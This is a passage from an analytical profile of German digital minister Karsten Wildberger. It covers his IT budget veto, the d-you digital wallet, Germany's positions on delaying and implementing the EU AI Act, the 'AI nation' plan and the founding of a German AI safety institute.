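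The veto gives the digital ministry some influence over other ministries' IT, because a ministry that needs approval has a good reason to accept a condition such as using a shared platform. Müller's remark to DW that "it's only a veto" therefore slightly understates it. Agora Digitale Transformation (2025) saw an opportunity to make federal IT more coherent and avoid duplication. heise online reports mixed reactions among the members of parliament responsible for the budget, although the two it quotes were positive. Ralph Brinkhaus of the CDU called the veto a milestone, and Moritz Heuberger of the opposition Greens called it great progress because it would show what the ministries were buying.

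The veto has no effect outside the federal administration. Germany's 16 states and its municipalities provide most of the services people use, such as address and car registration. They decide on their own IT, so Wildberger has to persuade them.

It is too early to say whether the veto saves money. heise online expected it to apply to the 2026 budget, but parliament was then days away from passing that budget. In its slides, the ministry gives the 2027 budget as the formal start and promises measurable savings by the end of 2027 and an evaluation in 2028.

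### How he runs the ministry

heise online describes a minister who works like the head of a product department. He sets deadlines, asks for particular features and wants to see measurable results. He dislikes the usual reporting chain, in which a specialist's report passes through several superiors and reaches the minister as a short summary, and he talks directly to the official in charge. The organisation chart of 1 May 2026, BMDS (2026), even has a staff unit for managing "goals and impact".

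This saves time, but long reporting chains give other people a chance to notice mistakes, and heise online warns that Wildberger overrides some of these checks. After his officials had finished their proposals for moving customers from copper lines to fibre, he added points of his own that nobody had yet agreed with the others involved. People in both the coalition and the opposition nevertheless call him diligent, and heise online credits him with a better grasp of telecommunications than his predecessors had.

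In spring 2026 Wildberger dismissed one of his two state secretaries, the senior officials who run a ministry directly under the minister. heise online gives neither a name nor a reason, but it was almost certainly Luise Hölscher. The ministry's chart from August 2025 lists her and Markus Richter (BMDS, 2025), while the May 2026 chart lists only Richter, responsible for all five departments. No reason was required, because the German government can send state secretaries into temporary retirement at any time. People in Berlin mainly took the dismissal as a message to the staff that Wildberger's friendly manner had limits.

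At about the same time, Merz and Klingbeil tasked him with saving another three billion euros as part of their plans for the next federal budget. The veto is an obvious tool for this, but the ministry does not expect to be able to measure the veto's savings until the end of 2027. It is also far from certain that cancelling IT projects could save that much, and some of the projects he would have to refuse might make the administration cheaper to run later.

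heise online's main criticism is that Wildberger runs a "state product agency" and neglects the political side of his job. It found him uncomfortable in debates about data retention, encryption and the individual's right to control personal data. This seems a fair description of his priorities, although a minister with a new department and a fixed date for his main product may have had little choice in his first year.

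### The modernisation agenda

About a week after taking office, Wildberger asked the Economic Council whether it was possible to repeal two laws for every new one. He named as candidates the supply chain law, which requires large companies to check their suppliers for human rights abuses, and the heating law, which is meant to make heating systems more climate-friendly. Other ministries were responsible for both laws.

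The supply chain law also applied to MediaMarktSaturn, so Potrafke's worry about old industries is relevant here. But repealing the law would help every large company in the country, and the business lobby had long demanded it, so this is weak evidence of favouritism. The two-for-one rule has a more practical weakness, which is that it counts laws, and one long law can cause more work than ten short ones. Since 2015 the federal government has had a "one in, one out" rule that counts the costs new rules impose on companies, which is a better measure.

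The cabinet adopted a fuller programme, the Bundesregierung's *Modernisierungsagenda* (2025), on 1 October 2025, and at the end of that year the federal and state governments presented a joint plan for digitalisation and less bureaucracy. In a June 2026 interview, Walsroder Zeitung's *Digitalminister Karsten Wildberger treibt Staatsmodernisierung voran* (2026), Wildberger said that 74% of citizens could register a change of address online, and that online car registration was in use nationwide and fully digital in states including Bavaria and Berlin. He added that the government had declared certain projects to be of "overriding public interest", so that authorities could decide on a mobile phone mast or a new bridge within weeks rather than years.

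These are real improvements for the people concerned, but the 74% are people who *could* use the service, and probably far fewer do. Müller suggested in 2025 that Wildberger's success should be judged by how many people take up digital services, and by that standard availability is only a first step. Some of the credit also belongs to others, since Hamburg developed the online change of address before the ministry existed and the current version of online car registration dates from 2023. For permits, "within weeks" describes what is now possible, not necessarily the average case.

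Two days after the interview, Wildberger presented a first interim report with the premiers of North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg and gave a positive assessment. Maier (2026), in *Digitalisierung in Deutschland*, wrote that modernisation was dragging on. The Left party objected that the reforms cut into workers' rights, a complaint that would get worse if Wildberger moved faster.

Wildberger had another progress report ready for 7 October. The day before, Bitkom called for more speed, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Digitalisierung* (2026), which also found some progress in the report. Bitkom had been one of the new ministry's warmest supporters in May 2025, so its impatience carries more weight than criticism from the opposition.

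### The digital wallet

Wildberger tied his reputation most closely to his promise that Germans would have a digital wallet on 2 January 2027. The wallet is a phone app that stores official documents for use online or in person. EU law requires every member state to offer one. The German app is free and voluntary to use.

On 9 September 2026 Wildberger presented the app's name, d-you. The "d" stands for "digital" and "Deutschland". Reuters' *Wildberger* (2026) reported that about 40 partners from business, science and administration would take part at the start, and Bitkom's *Am 2. Januar kommt in Deutschland „d-you“* (2026) counted 170 companies preparing for it. But the app will do much less in January than the government had planned, starting with only the identity card. The driving licence will come later, followed by a form of photo identification. Wildberger calls the app a "living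 product" that will grow. Software is normally launched this way, but the description also gives him a convenient response to the criticism that the app is unfinished.

Leisegang (2026), in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*, reported that the company building the digital wallet app was still looking for outside security experts in September. The researcher Bianca Kastl compared this to taking engineers aboard a moving train and then asking them about the brakes. The ministry had published the source code and planned to pay outsiders for finding flaws, but they were supposed to demonstrate the flaws in the finished app, which was not yet available. The federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, planned to publish its security requirements only at the end of the year, days before the launch.

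Privacy and security experts also object to the wallet's design. A wallet can prove that data are genuine either by sending them over a secure channel or by signing them. The online function of the German identity card uses a secure channel. The recipient trusts the data because they come directly from a real card, and a copy proves nothing to anyone else. The wallet instead uses data with a digital signature that anyone can check later. This is convenient because the recipient does not need a special connection. But if criminals steal a shop's customer records, signatures stored with them could prove to a buyer of the stolen data that the names and birth dates are real. The interior ministry chose signed data in October 2024, before Wildberger took office. He has kept to that decision, and his ministry rejects the experts' objections.

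Fourteen experts discussed the wallet at a Bundestag hearing on 6 October. Leisegang (2026) reports in *Fachleute warnen vor Sicherheitsrisiken und Vertrauensverlust* that critics among them said the wallet lacked important functions and needed better security to win people's trust. Nine days later the coalition passed the law the wallet needs. In *Schwuppdiwupp, die digitale Brieftasche kommt*, Leisegang (2026) criticised the law for weak data protection and too little oversight.

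The public seems open to the wallet but poorly informed about it. In a Bitkom survey of 1,004 adults in August and September, 53% wanted to use it, while 46% had never heard of the European project behind it. The second figure had been 52% at the start of the year (Hesse, 2026, *Bitkom-Umfrage*). Use in the first months will probably be far below 53%, because setting up an app takes more effort than expressing interest in a survey.

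Selected partners have been testing their services with the wallet since early November. At a presentation that month, DHL showed how customers could identify themselves when collecting a parcel, four universities showed digital student cards, and the software company Datev showed a digital ID for tax advisers. No bank presented anything, although opening an account is one of the most obvious uses. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026), the government will develop the app step by step into the German version of the EU wallet, which implies that the January version will not yet be the complete product EU law requires.

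In September the government hinted that it might postpone the launch if security risks remained. On 3 December, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Die digitale Brieftasche kommt* (2026) still gave 2 January as the launch date.

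## Artificial intelligence: his positions and decisions as minister

Merz's organisational decree also put Wildberger in charge of applying the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses loan applications, and AI that works as a safety component in products such as machines and lifts. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, train the systems on suitable data, document how they work, make sure a person can oversee them, and show that they meet these requirements before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes only have to be recognisable as such, and the Act imposes hardly any requirements on most other software. The European Commission supervises the large general-purpose models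 behind products like ChatGPT. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telephone and electricity networks, enforces most of the other rules together with the authorities that already supervise particular industries.

### Asking Brussels for more time

Wildberger first spoke about the Act as minister in May 2025, a week after taking office, at the annual meeting of the Economic Council of the CDU. He had been the association's vice-president until the day before. According to heise online's *New Digital Minister*, he promised to work out with his European colleagues how Germany could apply the Act in the most innovation-friendly way. He also said that the risks of AI are best managed "if you master the technology", an idea he has repeated in nearly everything he has said on the subject since.

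Two weeks later he went further. He wanted companies to have more time and considered some of the Act's provisions already outdated, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). At a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg that summer, he gave the late technical standards as a specific reason. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, without saying what that means for a program that reads CVs. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows their standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without the standards, it has to guess what the law requires. This is the best argument for a delay, and it applies whether or not one supports the Act.

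His position was moderate for that meeting. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that the Danish minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a halt to all new digital rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, warned that even talking about a delay would make companies less willing to prepare, though she did not rule one out.

By September Wildberger's criticism had become more fundamental. "We regulate before the market is there," he told the Financial Times in *Germany's new deregulation chief vows to be more subtle than Elon Musk*. A late standard justifies a delay, but this objection would apply even if every standard were ready.

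In late October the German government sent Brussels more than ten pages of requests. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* lists the main ones on AI:

- The high-risk rules should apply a year later.
- The EU should revise how it decides which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It relies mainly on the computing power used in training, and Germany wanted other criteria to count as well.
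- The human rights impact assessment for high-risk systems should go, with no replacement.
- The exemption for research should also cover tests in the real world.
- Relief that the Act grants to firms with fewer than 10 employees should extend to those with up to 249.

The article covered by the last request only lets small firms run parts of their quality management in a simpler form, although heise online warns that 99% of EU companies would escape many of the Act's obligations. The impact assessment matters more. It obliges a public authority that wants to use AI to allocate benefits, for instance, to write down beforehand who could be harmed and what it will do about it. The research exemption could also be very wide because, as heise online points out, it is not limited to research institutions, and training a model always involves research and development.

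These were the government's requests, and the ministries had negotiated over them for weeks, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole list to Wildberger personally. The delay is clearly his, because he had proposed it himself months earlier. He did not mention the impact assessment in his 2026 speeches in the Bundestag, at the Hannover trade fair and at the electronics fair IFA.

On 18 November, the day before the Commission presented its plans, he explained his thinking at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) quotes him as preferring a "learn-by-mistakes" approach. "Let's first build the products," he said, proposing to make sure afterwards that they were safe. France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, also supported the delay.

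### What the EU changed

The Commission's package of amendments is known as the digital omnibus because it changes several digital laws at once. The Commission gave the missing standards as one reason for it. Another, according to the text published by the Council of the EU, was that member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Germany was one of those states, and Wildberger's ministry was responsible for naming its authorities, so the ministry's lateness helped justify the delay he wanted.

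In April 2026, after the member states had agreed on their version of the omnibus, Wildberger told industrialists in his speech at the *Hannover Messe* (2026) that it still did "not go far enough". He wanted no double requirements for industries that already have their own safety rules. For example, a company building a robot arm with an AI system that detects people nearby would have had to satisfy both the EU's machinery rules and the AI Act.

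Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 but still had to adopt it formally, as the Austrian law firm DORDA notes. The agreement gives stand-alone systems such as recruitment software until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules, instead of 2 August 2026, according to Scheja & Partners' *Digital Omnibus on the AI Regulation*. AI built into products has until August 2028.

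| | German request, October 2025 | Agreement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 12 months' delay | 16 months' delay |
| AI in machinery | Consistent definitions in the AI Act and the machinery rules; in April 2026 Wildberger asked for no double duties in regulated industries | Manufacturers no longer have to meet both sets of rules cumulatively, but must provide equivalent protection |

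The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that until the new standards for machinery exist, manufacturers still have to assess the risks of their AI according to the current state of the art, and may be liable if they do not. The agreement therefore mainly removes duplicated paperwork.

Germany got more than it had asked for on timing. It is hard to say how much of this was Wildberger's doing. He pushed early and represented the EU's largest economy, but France, Denmark and the Czech Republic were also pushing in the same direction, and the standards would have been late regardless of what he did.

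### The German implementing law

The EU AI Act applies directly in member states, but each had to decide by 2 August 2025 who would enforce it. Wildberger said in May 2025 that he wanted a "lean approach" and would take a bill to the cabinet as soon as possible. The cabinet adopted it on 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Bundestag passed it on 11 June and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, agreed on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It entered into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. Wildberger could hardly have met the deadline, having taken office less than three months before it, but he was responsible for the eight and a half months between his promise and the cabinet's decision.

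The law makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority for AI, the single point of contact and the place for complaints, as the agency announced on the day the law took effect (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). But industries that already have a supervisor keep it, according to *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a summary of the cabinet's bill by KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association. A bank that uses AI to assess loans therefore deals with BaFin, the financial regulator. In areas such as education and social services, the authorities of the 16 states are responsible.

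The bill also contained help for companies:

- The Federal Network Agency runs a "regulatory sandbox", where a company can try out a new system under the agency's supervision and find out early whether it is legal.
- A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions can go ahead if the authority has not replied within 30 days. The AI Act itself foresees this wherever national law permits silence to count as approval.
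- A new coordination centre at the agency advises the other authorities and is meant to make sure that they all apply the Act in the same way.

The association KI Bundesverband commented on an earlier draft in *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), calling the 30-day rule a strong signal against delays and welcoming plans for an independent surveillance chamber within the agency. Philipp Hacker, a researcher in AI law, criticized the bill but told the Science Media Center that he liked its aim of keeping bureaucracy low and its attempt to give companies one place to go.

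Wildberger defended the design in the Bundestag on 20 March 2026. In *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026), he said Germany was deliberately adding nothing to the EU's requirements and creating no new "super-authority". He added that companies would keep their existing contacts and that the constitution limited how far the federal government could centralise supervision.

That is a reasonable defence, but the arrangement has a weakness that Wildberger has criticised in data protection. In September 2026 he complained that Germany interprets data protection law 17 times, because the federal government and each state have their own authority. The AI bill gives the states a similar role in education and social services. Unless the coordination centre works well, a company selling the same exam-marking software to schools in Bavaria and Hamburg could get different answers from the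 two states.

### Do rules hold back European industry?

Wildberger opened his Bundestag speech with the story of a young founder from Munich who had developed an AI system that makes production up to 20% more efficient. Her first customer was an American company because, he said, the legal framework there was faster and implementation easier. In Hannover he said that the American stock market had grown from about $25 trillion to almost $70 trillion in ten years, while the German one had grown from about €1.8 trillion to €2 trillion. A single American technology company, he said, was now worth more than all the companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, combined.

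We can't learn much about the AI Act from either example. The high-risk rules had not begun to apply when the founder found her customer, and software that optimises production would often not be high-risk anyway. The stock market figures cover a decade in which the Act mostly did not exist. In Hannover, Wildberger himself gave a different explanation, that Germany invents well but fails to turn inventions into large companies, partly for lack of capital. Postponing the AI Act does not solve that. His arguments about late standards and duplicated rules are much stronger because they concern costs one can trace to a particular provision.

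He also argued in the Bundestag that if Europe regulates every risk away in advance, others will set the standards and Europe will have no chance to build its values into the technology. This argument is plausible but incomplete. A country without its own AI companies has little say in how a model behaves, but a large market can impose its rules on foreign suppliers, as the AI Act attempts to do, even without a leading AI company of its own.

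Critics object mostly to who bears the risk. Three NGOs wrote to Virkkunen that the planned changes went "far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core elements of the AI Act and of data protection law. Members of the European Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that the package would increase risks for consumers and mainly benefit large American technology companies. "Learn by mistakes" is a sensible motto for a company testing its own product, but less so when a faulty program rejects a job applicant, who misses out on the job while the company learns from the mistake. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply during the delay, but the applicant would have to suspect that the program was at fault and then prove what it did, without the documentation the AI Act requires.

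Wildberger distinguishes between developing a product and selling it. He told the broadcaster ntv that rules which prevent a product from ever being created are "impossible", but that any AI system must pass strict tests before it reaches the market, according to osna.fm's summary of the interview, *German Minister Calls for Tech Freedom, Warning Against Premature AI Regulation*. He also called the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets indispensable. In *Federal Digital Minister*, a heise online interview about digitalisation and data protection, he said that removing hurdles must not encroach on fundamental rights.

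This position is closer to the AI Act than his rhetoric suggests. The Act largely exempts research and development, and its high-risk duties apply when a provider puts a system on the market or into use. Developers have to prepare for those duties earlier, because they cannot document training data properly afterwards. But "test strictly before selling" is a fair summary of what the Act requires for high-risk systems. That principle is harder to reconcile with his remark in November 2025 about building first and dealing with safety later.

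He has also argued that safety is good for business. "Safety is not a brake. Safety is our moat," he told the Bundestag, meaning that hospitals, authorities and factories will prefer AI they can trust. If he is right, German companies should want a credible way to prove their products are safe, which the delayed rules were supposed to provide.

### An "AI nation" by 2030

On 3 November 2026, at the government's annual digital summit, Wildberger presented a plan to make Germany an "AI nation" by 2030. Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) reports that he wanted to win people's support. He divided the debate into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No". Team Yes believes that prosperity, sovereignty and even democracy will depend on mastering AI, so the country must accelerate now and can deal with the rest later.

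The most detailed criticism came a day later from a digital rights organisation. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) describes a document written by a task force made up only of ministries. It says that the next 12 to 18 months are especially important, and that the United States and China are mobilising more money for computing infrastructure than the EU's entire annual budget. Its answer on AI models has four parts:

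1. Germany should secure "sovereign" access to the world's most capable models, which in practice means American ones.
2. European companies and trusted partners should develop capable models as a fallback.
3. German industry should build specialised models in fields where it has exclusive data and expertise.
4. The state should fund research into new kinds of AI and chips that might allow Europe to leap ahead.

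This is a sensible hedge. German companies can use the American models, the best there are, as long as they remain available, and have a fallback if they do not. The third part suits a country with many specialised manufacturers. But the fallback is only worth having if it is good enough to use, and that costs a great deal of money. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie found that the new measures lacked funding and that many of the others were existing plans under a new label. It warned that the European parts could become a fig leaf for continued dependence. It was also puzzled that the plan contains little or nothing about the AI Act and other EU laws, which is odd given how much time Wildberger had spent on them.

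Dividing people into two sides does not help him much either, because someone can want Germany to use far more AI and still ask for protection against a biased recruitment program. Wildberger made the same point when he called safety a moat.

The plan's most measurable targets come from the government's earlier data centre strategy, which aims to double Germany's data centre capacity from three to six gigawatts by 2030 and to quadruple its computing power for AI. At the opening of the IFA electronics fair in September 2026, Wildberger said that there were projects to support this timetable. He also hopes that AI can cut the time for approving infrastructure by 80 to 90%. The system is still under development, however, and much of the approval time goes on consultation and lawsuits, which AI cannot simply speed up.

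### Growth and jobs

In September 2026 Wildberger said that AI could bring Germany five per cent growth, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *Wildberger: KI kann Deutschland zu fünf Prozent Wachstum führen* (2026). By 1 December he was calling growth rates above "four or five per cent" totally realistic, in an interview with the news agency dpa published in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Digitalminister im Interview*.

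The German economy shrank in 2023 and 2024, barely grew in 2025, and last grew by more than 4% in 2010, when it was recovering from the financial crisis. An economy growing at 1% a year takes about 70 years to double, compared with about 14 years at 5%. Wildberger gave no date or calculation, and said such growth would require companies and the state to use AI on a completely different scale, adding that "we are too slow". His statement is therefore better read as a description of what he thinks is possible than as a forecast. It is also very optimistic for a country with an ageing workforce, since AI would have to make up for retiring workers before it could add to growth.

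He was more cautious about jobs. He could imagine many new ones appearing in such a scenario, but he called young people's entry into working life the greatest social challenge of the AI age and a "generational task". Some industries were already hiring fewer beginners because machines did certain tasks better. This is a problem even if total employment holds up. Junior lawyers, for example, learn by checking contracts. If software does that work, the firm saves money now but may lack experienced lawyers in ten years. Individual firms have little reason to train people whom their competitors can later hire.

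Wildberger said this required "a different contract" for bringing young people into work, but he gave no figures and proposed no programme. He considers a debate about an unconditional basic income premature. He said the country must first use the technology to create growth and then spend the proceeds on helping people through the change. In March he had told the Bundestag that machines do not buy groceries or go on holiday, so the gains have to reach people if growth is to mean prosperity. If companies stop hiring beginners before the growth comes, the money to help them will not be there yet.

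### The most capable models

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, set off a debate in Germany about AI-driven attacks on banks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested.

Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the National Security Council, chaired by Merz, decided on 8 June to set up such an institute. The institute is to study the abilities and risks of advanced models and work on common standards with similar bodies abroad. It began work in Berlin at the end of August without a ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" institution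 that draws on staff at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, and the Institute for Law & AI expects it to have no regulatory powers.

In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) noted that four cities were competing to host the institute while more important questions remained open, such as what happens when its researchers discover a serious risk. The institute has no powers over companies, but it can still be useful, as the British one is. It needs access to models before their release and people who know how to test them, and a few shared posts will not provide that. The plan of November 2026 commits the ministries to expanding the institute. This is probably the most important decision on advanced AI during Wildberger's time in office, though it was made by the whole government rather than by him alone.

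His own comments on risk are mostly about cyberattacks. In the December interview he said that AI and autonomous systems were changing the reach and speed of attacks. He mentioned the manipulation of networked cooling systems in supermarkets and urged companies and citizens to close known security holes. This is sound advice for most attacks, but it doesn't protect against a model that finds new holes.

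Wildberger has been consistent on American suppliers. At IFA he defined digital sovereignty as freedom of choice, which includes being able to switch providers and to say no. In December he rejected cutting Germany off from the United States and said it needed both American partnerships and European key technologies: "It is an 'and' and not an 'either-or'." The day before, *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* had reported his view that Europe could still catch up in AI. By his definition, Germany is not yet sovereign in AI, because customers cannot say no to the best models without an acceptable alternative.

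He has said little about the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI or that it could cause a catastrophe. Neither his three speeches of 2026 nor dpa's account of the December interview mentions it. He came closest in the Bundestag, when he said that AI "reasons, plans and acts" and that the values built into it determine whose interests it serves. He is probably familiar with these concerns. According to heise online, he experiments with AI agents, likes to talk about what AI will mean for humanity, and can discuss the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer and one of the field's best-known voices warning of this danger.
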